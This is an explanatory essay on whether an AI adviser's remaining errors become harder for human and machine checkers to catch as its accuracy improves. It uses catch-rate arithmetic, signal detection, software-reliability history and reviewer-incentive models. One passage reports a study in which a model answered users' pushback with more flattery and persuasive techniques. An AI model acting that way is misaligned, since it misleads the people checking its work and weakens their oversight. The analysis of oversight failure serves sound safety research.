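# Detecting the Remaining Errors of AI Advisers as Their Accuracy Improves

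## What the claim says and how to test it

An advisory system is a computer system that gives an answer or recommendation which a person may accept, change or reject. Examples include a chatbot that answers legal questions and a program that drafts code for an engineer. All such systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the output before acting on it. As developers improve a system, it makes fewer mistakes. The worry is that the remaining mistakes, called residual errors, also become harder for that person to notice, perhaps so much harder that the improved system does more harm than the earlier one.

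OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made an early version of this claim in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied its GPT-4 language model in March 2023. The company warned that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because people who find the model truthful on subjects they know something about come to rely on it. (A model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact.) The card later describes mistakes becoming harder for the average user to detect while users become less inclined to check for them. It doesn't quantify either trend, but it does report how much the model improved. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a text that the user had supplied.

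In 1983, Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace their concern about AI oversight to this irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) make a claim closer to OpenAI's in *Beyond Accuracy*, which they call the "accuracy paradox". They argue that the more accurate a model is, the more people rely on it and the less they verify, which leads to greater risk when a hallucination does appear. They do not conclude that developers should stop improving accuracy.

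### Three claims in one

"Greater risk when a hallucination appears" describes the risk once an error has occurred. It does not imply that total risk is greater. The worry combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: errors become fewer, people catch a smaller share of those that remain, and total harm goes up.

Newer models do not always make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, but that the problem remains stubbornly hard to solve fully. The company's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had hallucinated more than their predecessors. According to Techzine, o3 made more assertions overall, and so more right and more wrong ones.

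Developers have more often asserted that the catch rate falls than measured it. OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate "its mistakes become more subtle", so the people who rate its answers during training struggle to spot them. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code, for this reason. The announcement does not compare how many errors people caught in older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

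Accuracy alone also does not determine how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. For both to meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Counting the harm

Three quantities settle the total. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker recognises as wrong. An error that passes the check and that someone acts on is an escaped error, and *d* is the average damage one of these does. Then

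harm per answer = *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*.

If an older adviser gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a checker catches 80% of the errors, the checker misses 20. If a newer adviser gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong but the checker catches just half of those errors, the checker misses 5. People are better off despite the lower catch rate, provided that the average missed error does less than four times as much damage as before.

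There is a limit to how far worse checking can undo an improvement. Write *e*₀ and *c*₀ for the old rates and *e*₁ and *c*₁ for the new ones. The new escape rate is *e*₁(1 − *c*₁), and since a catch rate cannot go below zero, this can never exceed *e*₁. So if

*e*₁ ≤ *e*₀(1 − *c*₀),

that is, if the new error rate is no higher than the old rate of escaped errors, the number of escaped errors per answer cannot rise, even if everybody stops checking. In the example the line sits at 20 errors per 1,000, and the newer adviser, with 10, is safely under it.

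If accuracy improves less, more errors can escape than before. For example, if the newer adviser makes 40 errors per 1,000 and the catch rate falls to 40%, 24 errors escape, up from 20. This can also happen after a large improvement if the original checker was very good. If that checker caught 99 of the 100 errors, only one escaped, whereas with a newer adviser that makes 10 errors and a 50% catch rate, five escape. The worry is therefore most serious where checking used to work well and the gain in accuracy is modest, and least serious where people were already missing most errors.

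The limit applies to the number of escaped errors per answer, but not to *d*, the damage per error. Damage per error can rise because people give a trusted adviser more important work, or because a mistake that nobody notices for months spreads further than one found the same afternoon. If escaped errors fall from 20 to 5, total harm still rises if the average escaped error does more than four times as much damage as before.

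Higher volume can also increase the total number of escaped errors, even when the rate falls. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on fields such as patent examination and court filings, Naito (2026) calculates failures by multiplying the number of outputs by the error rate and the miss rate, and points out that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If an office's escape rate falls from 20 to 5 per 1,000 while its volume grows from 1,000 answers a month to 5,000, its escaped errors rise from 20 a month to 25. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra 4,000 answers were worth and on how people would have done that work otherwise.

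Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same product of error rate and miss rate but compares it with the time the tool saves. He reports how long an escaped error would have to take to deal with before the tool stopped being worthwhile, without estimating how long it actually takes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth having only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 divided by 0.03).

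### Four meanings of "harder to detect"

People who say that residual errors are harder to detect may have any of four things in mind, and the remedies differ.

The remaining errors may look more like correct answers. OpenAI's system card gives the example of a false statement among detailed, accurate ones, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that models deliver fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Training can contribute to this if it removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. To test for it, a researcher would mix errors from an old and a new system, hide which system made each one, and give them all to the same checkers, with the same amount of time for each system's errors.

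People may instead miss errors because they check less, even though the errors have not changed and a reader who looked would see them. This is called overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice that the person could have recognised or avoided. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the trust people feel, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure it. A test of this explanation keeps the errors fixed and varies how accurate people believe the adviser to be.

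Errors can also escape when people do check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks in many steps. They tested the code and looked at its output, but these checks didn't produce the evidence that could have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied greatly. Measuring how much they checked or how confident they were would therefore have given a misleading picture of how well they found defects.

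A third possibility is that the checker shares the adviser's blind spot. The two then have correlated errors, meaning they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose an adviser and a checker each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of cases. If they misjudge the same cases, both will be wrong on 10%, and the checker will catch none of the adviser's errors. An obvious example is a verifier (an AI model that judges another model's output) built from the same model as the adviser. Human checkers can share the adviser's blind spot too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a system trained on human judgements will make errors that resemble those humans do not spot, so a human reviewer is a poor second check.

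Finally, the error may be too rare to measure, even if it is obvious whenever it occurs. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* audited answers are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives the rule Lijo uses, that *k* clean audits give 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/*k*. Showing that an adviser errs less than once in a thousand answers therefore takes about 3,000 audits, all of them clean.

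Catch rates are harder to estimate, because only wrong answers provide information about them. By the standard sample-size formula, distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 50% takes about 40 errors from each system. Finding that many errors means auditing about 400 answers from an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, or 4,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time.

### Ability to discriminate and readiness to flag

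A catch rate is also not very informative on its own, because a checker can reach 100% by rejecting every answer. For this reason, signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering about detecting signals in noise, uses two rates. The hit rate, which is the same as the catch rate, is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags.

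Suppose every answer arouses some suspicion in the checker, wrong answers arouse more on average, and the checker flags any answer whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. The checker's ability to discriminate is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for correct answers, measured in standard deviations and written *d′* (unrelated to the damage *d* above). The checker's readiness to flag depends on the threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of answer, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

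A checker who flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones has a *d′* of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If the same checker becomes more reluctant to flag answers, so that the hit rate falls to 50%, the false-alarm rate falls to about 4.6% and *d′* is still 1.68. The drop from 80% to 50% in the worked example could therefore happen even if no error became harder to spot.

There is also a good reason to become reluctant. At the old threshold, 1,000 answers from the older adviser produce 80 justified flags and 180 false ones, while 1,000 from the newer adviser produce 8 justified flags and 198 false ones. Few people will keep investigating flags that are wrong 96% of the time.

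The threshold can also move the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a different study from the article by Li and colleagues with the same main title, had language models accept or reject pieces of work accompanied by more or less detailed records of how the work was done. More detail left *d′* essentially unchanged but raised the false-alarm rate by 21 percentage points. The hit rate was above 99% throughout, so the models' greater readiness to reject could catch almost no additional errors and mainly led them to reject correct work. The study used simple, planted errors and always left the contrary evidence visible, so this result may not apply to hidden errors. Developers can also set a machine checker's threshold deliberately. For example, OpenAI describes a search procedure for CriticGPT that trades off detecting more bugs against reporting more imaginary ones.

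### Noticing an error and putting it right

The formula assumes that an error does no damage once someone has noticed it. In practice, that person still has to find the right answer, often has to persuade others, and may have to undo the effects the error has already had.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, gives detection and correction separate probabilities. In its main case, the AI detects 80% of the errors it could detect and a reviewer corrects 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. The same arithmetic would leave 36 of the older adviser's errors doing damage instead of 20. The simulation also tests a combined design in which staff give an ordinary review to cases the AI has not flagged. In this design, failed corrections did more harm than missed flags, because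 flagged cases were not reviewed again.

A person can fail to persuade even a single machine that it is wrong. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed back, the more the model's replies used flattery and other persuasive techniques. Inside an organisation, the obstacle may be rank. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that a reviewer can be formally in charge but lack the time, evidence or authority to change the outcome.

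When an agent acts on its own, an error can be hard to reverse even after it is detected, because the agent may already have deleted the file or sent the payment. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to be able to intervene, override and reverse as well as monitor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists detection delay and unrecovered effects as separate things to measure.

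### What each kind of evidence can show

A direct test would give comparable workers either an older or a newer adviser for the same tasks, then have independent auditors check the final work without knowing which adviser each worker used. Lijo proposes a similar audit to compare work done with and without AI. Most available evidence covers only part of such a test.

Mathematical models show which combinations of assumptions imply that harm rises, and they can rule some out, as the limit on escaped errors does. They cannot supply the catch rate, but laboratory experiments can measure it because the researcher knows which answers are wrong and can change one thing at a time. However, the sessions are short, little is at stake, and errors usually have to be far more common than in a mature product.

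Many experiments rely on seeded errors, which someone deliberately places among real cases. These may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own errors. OpenAI tested CriticGPT both on bugs that people had inserted and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, but the ChatGPT bugs were ones that a human reviewer had already caught.

Tests of AI checkers can include many thousands of judgements with known answers, enough to measure blind spots that models share, but they reveal little about how a tired person behaves. Records of systems in use reflect real stakes and habits, but they contain only the errors that somebody eventually found, and Naito notes that institutions respond only to these. In the worked example, a log of caught errors would shrink from 80 entries to 5, an apparent sixteenfold improvement, while the number of errors that got through would fall only fourfold.

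## Why removing errors can leave the harder ones

A catch rate is an average over errors of different kinds, some easy to spot and some hard. If developers remove mostly the easy ones, the average falls even when checkers have not become careless or too trusting and still catch the same share of each kind.

### A lower average with the same checkers

Suppose an adviser makes 100 errors, 90 conspicuous and 10 inconspicuous. A checker catches 90% of the conspicuous errors and 30% of the inconspicuous ones, for a total of 81 + 3 = 84, and misses the other 16. A new version of the adviser makes 90% fewer conspicuous errors and 30% fewer inconspicuous ones, which leaves nine and seven. The same checker now catches, on average, 8.1 of the nine and 2.1 of the seven, or about 64% of the total. The catch rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the number of missed errors has also fallen, from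 16 to about six.

To see when this happens in general, let *w*ᵢ be the share of the old errors that belong to kind *i*, *c*ᵢ the catch rate for that kind, and *r*ᵢ the probability that the improvement removes an error of that kind. The old catch rate is *c*₀ = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, and the improvement removes a share *r̄* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ of all errors. Afterwards kind *i* makes up *w*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)/(1 − *r̄*) of the errors, so the new catch rate is

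*c*₁ = Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ / (1 − *r̄*).

The sum Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*c*ᵢ equals *r̄c*₀ + cov(*r*, *c*). The last term is the covariance, the weighted average of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)(*c*ᵢ − *c*₀), which is positive when the improvement tends to remove the errors that checkers catch most easily. Substituting gives

*c*₁ = *c*₀ − cov(*r*, *c*) / (1 − *r̄*).

So the remaining errors are harder to catch exactly when *r* and *c* covary positively. In the example, the covariance is 0.0324 and the improvement removes 84% of the errors, so the catch rate falls by 0.0324/0.16, or about 20 percentage points. Because the covariance is divided by 1 − *r̄*, the same positive covariance lowers the catch rate more when the improvement removes a larger share of the errors.

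This effect cannot, by itself, increase the number of errors that escape. That number is proportional to Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)(1 − *c*ᵢ), so raising any removal rate *r*ᵢ can only reduce it. In the example, each kind's removal rate equals its catch rate, so the developers removed as many errors as people caught in the old version. If everybody stopped checking the new version, 16 errors would escape, the same as before, and any errors people still caught would bring the number below 16.

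More errors can escape only if something else changes. People may check less, which lowers the *c*ᵢ, or the new version may make errors that the old one did not. Suppose the new version still cuts the conspicuous errors to nine but makes 22 inconspicuous ones instead of 10. Total errors fall from 100 to 31, but slightly more escape than before.

The covariance can also be negative. If developers target subtle errors in training and remove 90% of them but only 30% of the conspicuous ones, the remaining errors are easier to catch.

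| Version | Conspicuous errors | Inconspicuous errors | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 10 | 84% | 16 |
| New, mainly conspicuous errors removed | 9 | 7 | 64% | 5.8 |
| New, mainly inconspicuous errors removed | 63 | 1 | 89% | 7.0 |
| New, with extra inconspicuous errors | 9 | 22 | 47% | 16.3 |

The version with the 89% catch rate lets through more errors than the version with the 64% catch rate, so a high catch rate is a poor target in itself. However, the first version gets down to seven escaped errors with only 36 errors removed, while the second has 84 removed. Preventing an inconspicuous error reduces the number of escaped errors by 0.7 on average, compared with 0.1 for a conspicuous error. If both kinds take the same effort to prevent, developers should start with the inconspicuous ones.

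### Which way the covariance is likely to go

When human judgement guides training, there is reason to expect a positive covariance. If an adviser's raters overlook an error, training does not discourage it, and users who resemble the raters will probably overlook it too. OpenAI's CriticGPT is an attempt to break this link between the errors people overlook and the errors that survive training. Training against an answer key or a computer-checked proof breaks it because a wrong answer counts as wrong however convincing it looks to a person.

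*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) shows that correction can remove errors that a checker detects while leaving those it misses. The study tested three language models on 2,700 mathematics problems, with and without an automatic checker that interrupts a model's working when it detects a mistake and makes the model back up a few words. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points on answers where the checker flagged a mistake and barely changed on the others. Mistakes in prose, which the checker cannot read, remained. The experiment corrected answers as the models wrote them and did not retrain the models. A person might also catch errors that this checker misses.

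A positive covariance also requires that some kinds of error be harder to catch than others, and they clearly are. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), language models looking for flaws in chains of reasoning detected 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of fabrications but only 30–68% of omissions. Omissions were also the hardest for human readers to detect. Unlike a contradiction, a missing premise isn't on the page, so a reader can notice it only by knowing that it should have been there.

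### The precedent in software

Software engineers encountered a version of this problem decades ago. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published estimates of how often individual faults in nine of the company's products caused failures, based on problems that customers had reported. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the figures. In every product, roughly a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use, while about 1% or fewer would each cause one about every 19 months.

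Those few faults caused most of the failures. Each group's contribution to failures is proportional to its share of the faults divided by its average time between occurrences. For the first product in the table, the most frequent 1.9% of faults account for about 66% of failures, and the rarest third for less than 1%. If IBM had removed the most frequent 19% of faults from that product, the failure rate would have fallen by about 94%, leaving four-fifths of the faults in place. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concludes from the same figures that testing cannot catch about a third of failures, but this confuses faults with failures.

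Littlewood explains that programmers tend to fix frequent faults first, even without targeting them, because those faults will probably cause failures during testing. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system he analyses, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. Total testing time grew nearly 12-fold to achieve this 3.6-fold improvement.

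Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show the same slowdown in data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.26% over its first three recorded stages of debugging, but was still 0.077% three stages later. They then extended the trend to the standard for critical aircraft systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They estimated that meeting this standard would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal running speed.

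The software faults that remain after debugging are hard to find because they seldom cause a failure. A fault that crashes the computer once in 5,000 years is still obvious when it does. The software record therefore supports the claim that debugging removes frequent faults and leaves rare ones, but it provides no evidence that the remaining failures look more like correct output. An AI adviser could likewise be left with rare, absurd errors that any attentive reader would catch.

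Rare faults can also matter in aggregate. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of use on one machine will occur about twice a year across 10,000 machines, and a large program can contain many such faults. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* notes that errors that appear only after release are individually improbable but together often produce a significant rate of failure. Rare errors add up in the same way for an AI adviser with millions of users.

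### Alarms about rare errors

Removing errors also makes a warning less likely to be correct, even if the detector works as before. Suppose a detector screens 10,000 answers, flagging 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
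| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The last column is *hq* / (*hq* + *f*(1 − *q*)), where *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *q* the true error rate. The hit rate is 90% in every row. Errors fall a hundredfold, but alarms fall only from 1,350 to 509, because nearly all of the 509 are false alarms. To keep two-thirds of the alarms right at an error rate of 0.1%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045% instead of 5%.

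Whether such alarms are worth investigating depends on how serious the error would be. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, finding an error takes about 15 minutes of work at the 10% error rate, 65 minutes at 1% and more than nine hours at 0.1%. Nine hours is well worth spending to find a wrong dose of radiation, but not a spelling mistake.

In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) asked 12 language models to check calculations, including radiation doses. Half of the calculations contained a planted error. Nusrat then estimated what share of each model's alarms would point to a real error in a clinic where 1% of calculations are wrong. When the models saw only a colleague's final figure, the share was at most 9% for seven of them. For the five best checkers, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates assume that a model behaves the same way when errors are rare as it did when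 half the calculations were wrong.

False alarms can also introduce new errors, as well as waste time. One of the seven, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrongly rejected 16 of 150 correct results and proposed a wrong replacement figure each time. Suppose a physicist adopted all of this model's corrections in 1,000 calculations, ten of which were wrong. At the same false-alarm rate, the physicist would replace about 106 correct figures with wrong ones and fix ten at most. A checker like this could have been useful when errors were common, but once they are rare, anyone who adopts its corrections without checking them will add more errors than they remove.

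### What a run of clean checks proves

Lijo uses the rule that an auditor who checks *n* answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05. For small *q*, the left side is close to −*nq*, and the right side is about −3, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Butler and Finelli also use the expression (1 − *q*)^*n* to model software failures.

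The rule applies to false alarms too. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the five best checkers in Nusrat's test, raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. If the rate were 2% and 1% of calculations were wrong, only about a third of the model's alarms would be right.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the chance that a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, it is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer with no other evidence must first watch the program run for a billion hours without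 failure.

Few advisers need to be that reliable, and a computer can ask a chatbot questions much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours. Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They said this makes other doubts more important, such as whether testers can trust the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an output is correct.

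When advice is given in words, a person often has to check it, and people miss some errors. Suppose an adviser's error rate is *q* and auditors recognise a share *c* of its errors. If they find no errors in *n* answers, they have shown only that *cq* is below about 3/*n*, so the upper bound on *q* is about 3/(*cn*). For example, if an auditor who catches 30% of inconspicuous errors finds none in 3,000 answers, the adviser could still be making one such error in every 300 answers. If the auditor caught every error, the same result would put the upper bound at about one in 1,000.

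A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. Suppose an office audits 100 answers a week and the supplier replaces the model every three months. The office never collects more than about 1,300 audits of any one model, so under this strict rule it can never show an error rate below about 2.3 in 1,000. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if there is reason to think the new one resembles them. The audited answers must also resemble those people ask for in practice, since a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

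### Estimating the errors nobody found

The number of errors that checkers find is a poor guide to how many are left. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a large commercial system in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. They say a likely explanation is that testers had examined those modules more thoroughly. A high count of caught errors may therefore result from either poor work or thorough checking.

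One way to try to separate the two is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later see what share of a fresh catch has marks. With errors, two reviewers check the same work separately. If Anna finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, with 24 on both lists, then Ben has found 60% of Anna's errors. If he has also found 60% of all errors, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 in total. Together they have found 46, which leaves about four unseen. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

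The weak point is the assumption that Ben is no better at finding the errors Anna found than at finding others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, so the estimate can be compared with the true number. In one comparison, one AI reviewer found 56 of the errors and another found 64, with 35 in common. Song does not apply capture–recapture, but the formula would give 56 × 64/35, or about 102 errors in total. The two reviewers had found 85 between them, so the formula would suggest that 17 remained, when 65 actually did. Song's counts are approximate, because software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

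If the reviewers' detections had been independent, about 24 errors would have been on both lists instead of 35. Littlewood and Strigini explain why such overlaps are normal, using the example of separate teams that write the same program. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke. Similarly, two reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

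The bias comes from another covariance. If *c*_A and *c*_B are the two reviewers' catch rates, which vary from one kind of error to the next, capture–recapture gives about

*N* × *c̄*_A*c̄*_B / (*c̄*_A*c̄*_B + cov(*c*_A, *c*_B))

errors when the true number is *N*. If the two find the same kinds of error easy, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If each is good at what the other is bad at, it is too high. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the correlations between pairs of AI reviewers in which errors they detected lay between 0.2 and 0.54, though one pair's was close to zero on citations and numbers.

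The capture–recapture estimate can also get worse as the adviser gets better. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of conspicuous errors and 30% of inconspicuous ones, as in the example at the start. The method gives an estimate of about 96 errors for the old adviser, which made 100, and about 13 for the new one, which made 16. The reviewers will have found 12.5 of the new adviser's errors on average, so the estimate implies that fewer than one is still hidden, when the true figure is 3.5. Errors that neither reviewer could recognise don't enter the estimate at all.

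Another way to estimate how many errors remain is to plant some and measure what share the checkers catch. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found such a gap in a system that answers questions from a database. The system's automatic checks held back 70–100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced. At that rate, the checks would catch about 44 of 100 real errors and miss 56. Someone who assumed an 80% catch rate would estimate from those 44 that there were 55 errors in total and that only 11 had been missed.

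Both methods would work well if one could establish that the reviewers were independent, or that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. Independence is hard to establish. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions of a program that vote on an output every second, where each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit to test whether clinicians and language models make errors on the same cases. At the error rates in its worked example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of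 audits with 20,000.

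## How better advice changes the incentive and the skill to check

A better adviser can lower the share of errors that checkers catch, both conspicuous and inconspicuous. The examples with these two kinds of error held both shares constant. When advice improves, each check is less likely to find anything, so people have less reason to make it, and they may also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Economists have modelled both effects.

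### The contracting paradox

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they call the human–AI contracting paradox. Suppose a company wants an employee to review everything an AI adviser produces but can't see how carefully the employee reads. If the adviser is nearly always right, an employee who approves everything gets almost the same results as one who reads closely, so the company has to offer a larger reward for close reading as the adviser improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company may respond by delaying the technology, by letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

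Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans made the related argument in 2020 that people work harder to gather information for a decision when they have authority over it. A firm may therefore want to leave people in charge even where the AI would decide better, as Athey explains in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*. In some cases improving the AI hurts the firm because people make less effort, so a less reliable AI can be the better choice.

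There is some evidence that people respond this way. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time and effort on each résumé and assessed applications more accurately than those with a higher-quality AI.

However, the paradox concerns the price of oversight. A company that drops review because it finds it too expensive may still miss fewer errors than it did before its AI adviser improved.

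### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) state the problem in a general form and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In their notation, *p* is the adviser's error rate, *e* is the reviewer's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, *q*(*e*) is the catch rate at that effort, and *c*(*e*) is the cost of the effort. A reviewer who notices an error corrects it, so the final output is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

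They assume that each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the one before, that it raises the catch rate by no more than the one before, and that full effort catches every error. The reviewer knows the error rate and the payment rule and cares only about money and effort. The employer sees whether outputs are correct but not how hard the reviewer worked. Payments cannot be negative.

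Suppose the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct output. A little more effort raises the chance of a correct output by *p* × *q*′(*e*), where *q*′ is the rate at which the catch rate rises with effort. The reviewer keeps adding effort until the extra reward equals the extra cost:

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

To hold effort at a given level, the bonus *R* must be *c*′(*e*)/(*p* × *q*′(*e*)), which doubles whenever the error rate halves. The employer also pays this bonus on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct. The first impossibility theorem therefore states that, for a risk-neutral reviewer and any payment that is linear in the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where the constant *C* depends on the effort the employer wants. Random spot checks do not lower this minimum, because if the employer audits one output in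 ten, the bonus on an audited output has to be ten times as large.

The other theorem covers risk-averse reviewers and non-linear payment rules, such as a prize for exceeding 99% accuracy. In these cases, the expected payment must be at least *μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*)), where *μ* converts money into the reviewer's satisfaction and *μ*⁻¹ converts it back. The reasoning starts from the same balance of reward and cost. At final accuracy *x*, the remaining error rate is 1 − *x*, which is proportional to *p* for a given effort. The reward must therefore rise with accuracy at a rate of at least *C*/(1 − *x*), and adding up these increases gives the logarithm. The bound grows without limit, but slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold and log(1/*p*) only threefold.

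The proof of this theorem requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can do better. Suppose the adviser errs 1% of the time, *q*(*e*) = *e*, effort costs *e*²/2 per answer, and the employer wants an effort of 0.8. A bonus for each correct answer would have to be 80, so the employer would pay almost 8,000 per hundred answers on average. If the employer instead pays 97.5 for a batch of 100 answers only when all are correct, the reviewer chooses the same effort because a single missed error loses the reviewer the whole payment. The employer then pays about 80 per batch on average.

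This does not eliminate the problem. For a batch of fixed size, the payment still grows without limit as *p* falls, so the batch has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*, reaching 1,000 answers at an error rate of 0.1%. A reviewer who works as agreed still loses the prize 18% of the time. Most importantly, the employer needs to find every error in the batch, which is the job the reviewer was hired to do. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors, so the reward does not depend on the adviser's own error rate.

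### When more errors escape

Most employers will not raise the bonus each time the adviser improves. Suppose *R* stays at 5, with *q*(*e*) = *e* and an effort cost of *e*²/2 as before. The reviewer then chooses *e* = *pR*, up to the maximum of 1. At an error rate of 20%, the reviewer makes full effort and catches every error. At 10%, the reviewer makes half the effort and catches half the errors, so escaped errors make up 5% of all outputs. At 1%, the reviewer catches only one error in twenty, but escaped errors make up just 0.95% of outputs.

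When the reviewer checks with less than full effort, the share of outputs that are escaped errors is *p*(1 − *pR*). As the error rate *p* falls, there are fewer errors to miss, but the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Escaped errors peak at 1/(4*R*) of outputs when *p* = 1/(2*R*), which is half the error rate below which the reviewer starts to hold back. They are less common at either extreme because the reviewer stays fully alert with a bad adviser and has few errors to miss with a nearly perfect one. With *R* = 5, the peak is at an error rate of 10%.

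What counts as intermediate depends on the stakes. If *R* is 50, the reviewer makes full effort until the error rate drops below 2%, and escaped errors peak at an error rate of 1%, where they make up 0.5% of outputs. A profession with strong incentives to check can therefore go through several generations of better advisers before it has this problem, and the problem is smaller when it comes.

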